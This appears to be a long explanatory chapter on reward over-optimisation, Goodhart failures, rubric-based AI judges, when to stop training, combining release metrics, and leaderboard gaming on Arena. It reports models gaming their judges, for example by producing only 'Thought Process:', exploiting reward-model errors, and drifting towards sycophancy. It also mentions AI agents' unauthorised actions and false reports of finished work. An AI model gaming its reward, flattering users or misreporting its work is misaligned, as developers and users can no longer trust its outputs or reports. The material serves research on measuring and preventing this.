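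Rubrics make many more tasks available for training. Experts write the criteria once, and the judge applies them to thousands of responses. Each decision is also narrower than "which response is better?", and developers can see which criteria a model fails. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where training with a checklist-based judge produced better models than training with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of reward models.

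But using a judge brings back the risk of rewarding a response for how it sounds. Some judges approve answers that contain only a single symbol or an opening phrase. In one test, such answers fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15%. When researchers trained a model with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's responses became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, half of the training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

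Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones would. In one experiment, judges that reason before deciding were harder to fool, but the trained model eventually learned to produce responses that fooled both its own judge and the stronger judge used to evaluate it. With such responses, it won 90% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

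These problems don't always lead to failure. The judge used by Arunkumar and colleagues did no harm, and when other researchers planted eight biases in judges, the models being trained never found two of them. Mixing methods also reduces the risk. For instance, a program can check the dose in a medical answer against a reference table, leaving only the explanation to the judge.

A rubric can also be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly. A rubric that doesn't penalise irrelevant advice has the same flaw as the verifier that rewarded padding, because a response that mentions everything will collect the most points. In one medical experiment, the share of newly awarded criteria that the response didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but when other judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they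 still preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

A developer can tell these problems apart by asking experts to grade a sample of responses from late in training, both criterion by criterion and as a whole. If the experts disagree with the judge about individual criteria, the developer needs a better judge. If they agree on every criterion but still think the response is bad, the rubric needs rewriting.

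## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect measure

Correcting a rubric or a test suite removes some of its errors but rarely all of them, so developers usually train on a measure they know to be flawed. This is often the right decision, because a flawed measure can still separate most good answers from bad ones, and a moderate amount of training on it can improve a model considerably. The developer then has to decide when to stop training on it.

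### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort proxy failures into four kinds. *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates each with an example about height and basketball.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 inches. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

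Extremal failure happens when very high scores come from unusual circumstances, where the measure may no longer match the goal. For example, height often helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

In causal failure, the proxy and the outcome are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the outcome. Someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats failed in this way.

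Adversarial failure requires someone with a different goal who knows about the measure. For example, if a team selects players by height, some applicants will lie about theirs.

Extremal failure best explains why a proxy can work under light optimisation and fail under heavy optimisation. If a system picks the highest-scoring of four answers, the winner is usually one the model produces fairly often, and the people who supplied the reward model's data probably compared similar answers. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000, the winner may be unlike anything those people saw, in which case its score is little better than a guess.

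### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

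The true score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the drift from the starting model, two formulas fitted the results well:

best of n samples: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's score is zero. The number a measures how much optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both have to be fitted to data, and their values differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

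For best-of-n, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each number of samples corresponds to a value of d. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25. It also assumes that the proxy score equals d, because proxy scores in the experiment eventually rose in roughly a straight line.

| Samples to choose from | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
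| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = 2 and falls back to its starting level by d = 4, while the proxy score doubles. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. Six samples already give about three-quarters of the possible gain, and using 1,000 samples instead of the 147 at the peak loses only 5% of that gain. A developer therefore doesn't have to find the exact peak, as long as they notice the decline before going far past it.

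Under reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance. Developers can't apply a safe value of d from one method to the other, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. The two methods look more alike when the true score is plotted against the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, since simple regressional failure would only have slowed the improvement. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

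The experiment's main limitation is that it used another reward model as the ground truth. It shows what happens when a reward model misjudges what its labellers prefer, but not what happens when the labellers prefer something that doesn't help them, such as flattery.

### What later experiments added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Penalising long answers didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

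Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one. They used a model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the drift allowed, their theory gives

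best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M. Under the formula, twice as much drift is then worthwhile and the best achievable gain rises by about 40%, a modest improvement for a thousand times as much data. The improvement may be smaller if a developer collects more data but keeps the drift limit fixed.

In the experiments, the peak true score followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. The researchers tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, without updating a language model's weights or using human judgements.

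### Can a proxy be safe to optimise fully?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They prove that if a model can mix its behaviours in any proportions, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks every possible model in the same order as the true reward, and the other is useless because it scores all models equally. (The only other exception is a true reward that is itself the same for every model.)

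Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, this proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning just the attic every day has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

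Even so, training on the proxy would not necessarily do harm. A robot that maximised it would clean the attic and the bedroom every day, which is worth at least 2 and beats both routines. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, although only an unhackable one guarantees that no hacking will occur. They prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of models. This result applies to a developer choosing among five finished versions, but the measure they have may not be one of the unhackable ones.

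*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the starting model's behaviour is hackable only if the model that maximises it is worse than the starting model. This may be too lenient for choosing a stopping point. If the proxy in the table reached its maximum at d = 3.9, it would not count as hackable, even though maximising it would lose about 90% of the possible gain.

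### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit some of what people value. In their example, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, but attention is limited, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table adds invented numbers and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

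| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Too far | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the system had given too little weight to revenue and engagement. Later, each small gain in the proxy brings a larger loss in everything else. The last 0.1-point gain in proxy reward lowers total value by almost 2 points.

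Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under certain conditions. Resources must be limited, trading one valued thing for another must eventually stop being worthwhile, at least one valued thing the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough, and the system must keep pushing the proxy towards its maximum. The theorem doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and real training runs may stop before then. It also applies less clearly where no trade-off exists. For example, a model can often make an answer kinder without making it less accurate.

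They also prove that people can guarantee improvement by regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. But someone still has to notice when community well-being falls, and that may be the hardest of the four things to measure.

### When a drift penalty gives no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a drift penalty can fail to limit the effect of a reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

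Suppose the starting model has a 1/t³ chance of giving an answer whose score is too high by at least t. An error of 1,000 or more then occurs once in a billion answers. A trained model could produce such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, but its drift would be only about 0.15. If it instead produced an answer with an error of a million or more once in 100,000 times, its average reward would also rise by at least 10, with a drift of about 0.0003. In both cases, the quality of almost all its answers would be unchanged. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, exploiting them to raise the average reward by 10 would require a drift of 50.

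If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the model, provided that quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly proves that the tails of the gap between a goal and its measure determine whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a drift of about 13, so a penalty on drift would easily have discouraged it. But they couldn't search every possible string, and future reward models may behave differently.

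The theorem shows that such exploits exist for heavy-tailed errors, but not that training would find them. A pass-or-fail verifier can't have this problem because no reward exceeds 1, though a model can still exploit faulty tests in the verifier. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the true scores in the 2022 experiment fell because the reward model's largest errors tended to be on bad answers, which breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality.

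### A procedure for stopping

None of these theorems gives a developer a stopping point, because they depend on quantities that nobody knows in advance. A developer can instead look for the peak during training:

1. Choose a second measure that is closer to the wanted outcome, even if it's too slow or expensive to use as a reward, and keep it out of training.
2. Train on the proxy for a while, save the model, and score a sample of its new answers with both measures.
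3. Plot the two scores and continue for as long as the better measure is rising.
4. When the better measure falls by more than chance would explain, go back to the best saved version.
5. Collect fresh judgements of that version's answers, update the proxy and start again.

The gap between the two scores becomes a reason to stop when the proxy score keeps rising but quality starts to fall. A gap alone is not enough, because in the best-of-n table the proxy overstates quality from the beginning, and stopping at the first visible gap would give up most of the improvement.

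The easiest second measure to set up is another reward model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the AI model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This method can detect quirks that come from one half of the data, but not a preference for flattery that appears in both. Meta's 65% limit on win rates, adopted after version 12 of CharacterFlywheel, is even easier to set up.

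Fresh judgements help because the reward model learns about the kinds of answer that the model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run of length d into k rounds, with new feedback for each, would add

b × d × log k

to the true score. At the peak of a single round, the true score is exactly b × d, so a second round of feedback would raise the gain by 69% without any extra drift. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

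### Ye and Benton's experiments on writing

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this kind of procedure on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce, and gave each piece of work a detailed review and a score. The reward came from a much weaker grader based on the same model that did the writing.

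First, the researchers trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated this gain as the maximum possible and measured how much of it other methods could achieve with fewer reviews.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, without updates | 8% | 39% |
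| Weak grader with a rubric based on expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader retrained on expert reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more reviews | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the rubric experiments, the researchers trained for 50 steps at a time and then had the expert review 100 new answers. They updated the rubric whenever the expert's score had fallen by at least one standard deviation. Only the first rubric improved the stories much. Later ones soon led to over-optimisation again, and for research plans the rubrics did no better than the original grader. Most of the expert's reviews were used to check for over-optimisation and choose between graders, so these checks can take up a large part of the expert effort.

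Retraining the grader's weights worked much better. The retrained graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at regular intervals, without waiting for a fall. When they trained a grader only on the expert's scores, without the written reviews, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. Asking experts to explain their judgements may therefore be a better use of money than asking for more scores.

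The point at which over-optimisation began also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer can't rely on the number of steps that worked last time. Over-optimisation was hard to reverse, which is a good reason to save versions of the model often.

The expert in these experiments was a language model, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even the expert's scores were an imperfect measure. When Ye and Benton trained a model on those scores for too long, its answers became increasingly alike, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop. A developer who uses a better measure to limit training should still read some of the answers.

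### Four ways to limit the pressure

Early stopping is the simplest approach and needs no change to the reward. But it can only choose among the models that a training run passes through, and it depends on a second measure good enough to show the peak.

A drift penalty applies throughout training, but it may add little to early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the model had drifted, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation for a given amount of drift. The disagreement may come from differences in training settings, since Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to them. Either way, the developer needs some evidence of true quality to choose the penalty's strength.

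An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If five models score a strange answer 9, 2, 2, 1 and 2, the average is 3.2 and the lowest is 1, so exploiting the first model's quirk no longer produces a high score. Like adding more model judges, using an ensemble doesn't correct errors that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and the title of one includes the caveat that they "do not eliminate reward hacking". Over-optimisation still occurred with Ye and Benton's rubric method, which used an ensemble of three grading prompts.

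Quantilisation picks at random among good answers instead of searching for the best one. Skalse and colleagues list it as a possible alternative to maximising reward. A system might rank the starting model's answers by proxy score and pick one at random from the top 1%, so that no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model. This addresses extremal failure in particular. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid that kind of failure, but optimising too hard leads away from them.

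The difference from a drift penalty is clearest with the one-in-a-billion answers in the heavy-tailed example. A model could raise their frequency to 1%, a ten-million-fold increase, with almost no drift penalty, because drift is an average over all answers. Picking from the top 1% would raise their frequency to at most one in ten million. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since choosing from 100 samples can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

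However, a quantiliser can't give an answer that the starting model never gives, so it's a poor way to teach a model something new. It also limits harm without ensuring any benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, raising the minimum score for choosing an answer eventually gives answers no better than the starting model's average. Choosing from the top 0.01% instead of the top 1% could therefore make the answers worse as well as riskier, and we would need a better measure to notice.

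## Combining several measures and deciding on release

Since every measure misses something, developers usually collect several, and different models often score best on different measures. A developer can combine the measures into one weighted score, set a minimum score that a model must reach on some of them, or keep some out of training and use them to check the result.

### Weights and floors

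Suppose a developer scores two finished models from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, safety and how much users like them, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Liking | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.755 |
| Model Q | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.822 |

Q has the higher total. If the developer also requires a safety score of at least 0.90, Q is out and P wins.

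A weighted sum lets strength in one measure make up for weakness in another. Safety and liking have equal weights here, so Q's lead of 0.40 in liking outweighs its deficit of 0.15 in safety. To reverse the result, the developer would have to raise safety's weight to about 52% of the total, if the other two kept their proportions. Even then, a less safe model could win by being popular enough. With a floor on safety, popularity can't make up for a safety score below it.

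A measure's weight is also a poor guide to its influence. Helpfulness has the largest weight, but P and Q are almost equally helpful, so it contributes only 0.008 to the gap between them, while liking contributes 0.12. A developer should look at how much the candidates differ on each measure before settling the weights.

With a floor of 0.90, a safety score of 0.91 counts the same as 0.99. A model can also clear the floor by luck. On a test of 400 prompts, a model whose true score is 0.89 will reach 0.90 a little over a quarter of the time. Requiring the bottom of the margin of error to clear the floor would prevent most of these passes, but a model would then need to score about 0.93.

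An average can also hide a serious failure. If 5% of prompts concern self-harm, a model could answer all of those unsafely, answer 95% of the others safely, and still average just over 0.90. The developer needs a separate minimum score for each group of prompts where failure would be serious.

Sometimes no trade-off is necessary, because one version does best on every measure and so ranks first under any set of positive weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are with legitimate ones, and Astra does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

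### Training with a floor

Developers can build a floor into training as well as into the final choice. In a method called Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, one model learns to predict which answers people find more helpful and another learns to predict which they find more harmful. Training then maximises

average helpfulness − b × drift, subject to average harm ≤ a chosen limit

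The usual way to solve this is to give safety a weight that adjusts automatically. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version in which ordinary goals keep fixed weights, while each goal with a minimum score gets an adjustable weight, called a multiplier. The multiplier rises when the model scores below the minimum and falls when it scores above it, but never goes below zero.

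An invented example shows the difference from a fixed weight. A model can answer a risky question in detail, which scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, or carefully, which scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. It starts by giving each answer half the time, and b is 0.1. The table applies the rule for the best trade-off between reward and drift.

| Weight on safety | Careful answers | Careful answers if the detailed one becomes more helpful (1.0) |
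|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.52 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.72 | 99% | 90% |

A fixed weight of 0.52 produces careful answers 90% of the time at first, but only 55% once the model can give more useful detail. A floor of 90% would instead raise the weight to 0.72, so the developer wouldn't have to guess the new value. This makes floors especially useful when a model's abilities are changing.

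The method does not guarantee a safe model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that adjusting a multiplier doesn't ensure that training produces a model that is both safe and as helpful as the limit allows. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit, and proves that the best model under this penalty can exceed the limit by only a small, known amount. This guarantee still covers only average harm, not the harm of each answer. Some later variants of Safe RLHF instead require high confidence that the model meets the limit, or put conditions on the whole distribution of harm scores.

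All of these methods also rely on a trained model to score harm. A language model can appear to meet the limit by giving harmful answers that the scoring model misjudges. This is another case of over-optimisation.

Someone still has to choose the floor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) required the trained model to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between the starting model and one that always picked the highest-scoring answer. If those two scored 0.50 and 0.80, the floor would be 0.71. A floor set this way is always within reach, but 70% has no particular connection to what users need.

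OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a constraint in a released product. OpenAI trained the model to be as helpful as possible within the company's safety policy, whereas earlier models had learned either to help fully or to refuse. The company reports much more helpful answers, less severe failures and better safety, especially on questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. OpenAI compared the model with models trained to refuse, so the results don't show whether a constraint works better than a well-chosen weight.

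### How developers choose weights

OpenAI writes that the relative weights of its reward signals shape a model's behaviour, but it hasn't published them. Meta has published some of its weights, and it settled on a small one for Love reactions by trial and error. Trial and error is probably unavoidable for most products, because a weight's effect depends on how easily the model can raise each score.

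If flattery is easy to learn and accuracy is hard, even a small weight on user approval may change the model more than the developer expects. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, claims that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. That is too strong, since a large enough weight on a harder reward can lead training to optimize that reward.

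Developers can sometimes estimate a weight from data. Medical rubrics, for example, tend to favour long answers. OpenAI ran several of its models at different length settings and estimated how much extra length alone raised their scores on HealthBench, its test of health advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before this adjustment but loses by 50.9 to 57.7 after it, because its answers were nearly 50% longer.

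### Measures kept out of training

A measure used as a reward in training can't also provide independent evidence that the training worked. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, it used sycophancy scores for the model's responses as a reward. The main GPT-5 model then scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a test of fixed conversations, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

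The A/B figures are the stronger evidence because they come from real conversations that nobody picked in advance. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also scored the tests. If it did, any kind of flattery the grader missed wouldn't show up in any of these results.

OpenAI separated training from testing more clearly for GPT-6 Astra. It tested resistance to jailbreaks using prompts written by attacking models, and half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had not helped create the training data. Resisting an unfamiliar attacker is better evidence that the model has learned something general.

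Developers can make an audit less reliable without ever training on it. If they run it on ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, they have optimised for the audit, though only lightly. A team should therefore use some tests only on the final candidate, and replace those tests if the candidate fails and the team trains it further.

### Choosing a version is also optimisation

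Companies change their chatbots often, and they commonly release a change only if it does well in an A/B test. If the test favours versions that keep users coming back, this works like a slow form of evolution, in which developers produce variants and the ones that raise return visits survive. The process selects for models that hold on to their users, whether or not anyone set out to build one.

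The effect is easy to estimate. If versions vary along a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the metric. The expected effect on the outcome is

correlation between metric and outcome × 1.54

With a correlation of −0.3, each release lowers the outcome by about 0.46 standard deviations. Eight releases lower it by about 3.7 standard deviations if the losses add up.

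Return visits and real benefit go together across models in general, since a broken model loses users. But the finalists in an A/B test have usually passed the same accuracy tests. If they differ mainly in how flattering they are, return visits and real benefit can be negatively correlated among them.

The total loss of 3.7 standard deviations may be small in absolute terms, because a standard deviation here is the typical difference between candidate versions. If the share of users who get good advice typically varies by half a percentage point between versions, eight releases would lower it by 1.8 points. Noise in the measured metric also weakens the selection. If half the metric's variation is noise, the loss per release falls from 0.46 to 0.33 standard deviations. The losses add up to 3.7 only if each release starts from the last winner, the new candidates vary as much as the old ones,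 and the correlation stays the same.

Choosing releases by A/B test resembles training in the most important respect, because both repeatedly favour whatever scores well, so a small bias can accumulate. But selection is much weaker. Picking one of ten versions gives at most 3.3 bits of information, or 27 bits over eight releases, while a training run may use tens of thousands of rewards. A/B testing also can't create an exploit that none of the candidates contains, and staff can read the winning version's answers before releasing it.

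The comparison becomes closer when developers learn from the results. A team that sees a warmer version win will probably build warmer candidates next time and may add warmth to the training reward.

Lambert reports that the leading people who train model behaviour at AI companies aren't thinking about raising retention. That is some evidence that the companies aren't deliberately seeking engagement. But OpenAI's release tests looked at usage patterns, and those can influence which version is released to the public, regardless of what the people training the models intend.

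### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-documented case of selection by votes. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that companies could test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

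Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to see how much luck could contribute, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. With a margin of error of 20 points, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

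The two sides disagreed more about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

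New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding the version voters like best. Arena considers this second part a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but whether it is a benefit depends on why voters like that version.

The votes can also help companies train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

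### Llama 4 and the effect of style

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that people couldn't download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled this version as optimised for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

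Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The experimental version's answers were longer, with more formatting and emoticons. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems. The fall of 30 places overstates the difference in scores, since many models score nearly the same, but a buyer who relied on the ranking would still have got a different model from the one ranked.

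Arena can adjust its scores for style by adding a term to the pairwise-comparison formula for each difference in style:

log odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

If voters choose longer answers more often than the models' scores would predict, c₁ accounts for the effect, and longer answers no longer raise a model's score. With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth.

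Arena later added emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. In this analysis, length had a coefficient about eight times as large as headings, according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

These adjustments can remove credit for quality as well as for style. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers. The formula also corrects only for features its designers included, so a model could still win votes by sounding confident.

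### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a company then releases one, Arena labels that version's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that publishes a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

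These rules deal with lucky scores and with switched models like Maverick. They don't include the two main proposals by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private result and to cap each company's private versions at a fixed number, such as three at a time. Companies can therefore still search for whatever voters prefer.

Arena has also begun to rank models by their performance on longer tasks, using signals such as file downloads, retries and users' complaints. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two mistakes in the early scoring. One score counted how often a model fixed an error after a user corrected it, so a model that made more errors had more chances to earn credit. Another measured how quickly models recovered from failed commands, but it left out sessions without failures. Arena changed both scores in autumn 2026 so that getting things right the first time counts.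 In October it added an index of failures that users' votes might not reveal, such as unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work.

### A release procedure

Before seeing any results, a developer should name the release metrics, the minimum acceptable scores and the number of versions it will compare. Otherwise, a team with a hundred measures can nearly always find some that favour the version it already wants to release. These metrics should include at least one that would get worse if the model became more flattering.

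A long-running control group can reveal slow decline. Suppose each of eight releases lowers the quality of advice by half a point, but an A/B test can detect only changes of two points or more, so every release passes. If the developer keeps a random group of users on the original version, comparing the two versions after eight releases will show a loss of four points. These users miss improvements in the meantime, so the group should be small, and they should still receive urgent safety fixes.

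Expert testers need the power to block a release, because they may notice a problem that no metric covers. GPT-4o's testers sensed that something was off but could not block the release. At the time, OpenAI's tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

Testers will sometimes be wrong, and Lambert notes that models often feel odd for reasons that are hard to identify. The team therefore needs to decide in advance how to handle disagreements. For example, if two testers independently report the same problem, the release could wait until someone has written a test for it and run it on both the old and new versions. A delay of a week or two usually does less harm than releasing a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people. Recording what testers predicted and what happened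 would also help the team learn whose warnings are reliable.

Before release, the developer should decide which results would trigger a return to the old version, and keep that version available. It should then expand access gradually and watch for problems. The faulty GPT-4o update reached all its users before staff recognised the problem, and a slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them.

### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

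After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. Its later system cards show progress on most of the changes listed in the table.

| Promise in May 2025 | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | GPT-5 had a fixed test and measurements from live traffic |
| Improve offline tests | New tests cover emotional reliance and mental health, and the company simulates deployment |
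| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, but an earlier update went out despite a worse self-harm result |
| Explain the known limits of smaller updates | The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 had its own system card, which disclosed that result |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania. To simulate deployment, OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and counts policy violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, while disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted the increase because the rate was low and the model met its "safety bar".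 This bar is a floor, but OpenAI didn't state its value, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to failing.

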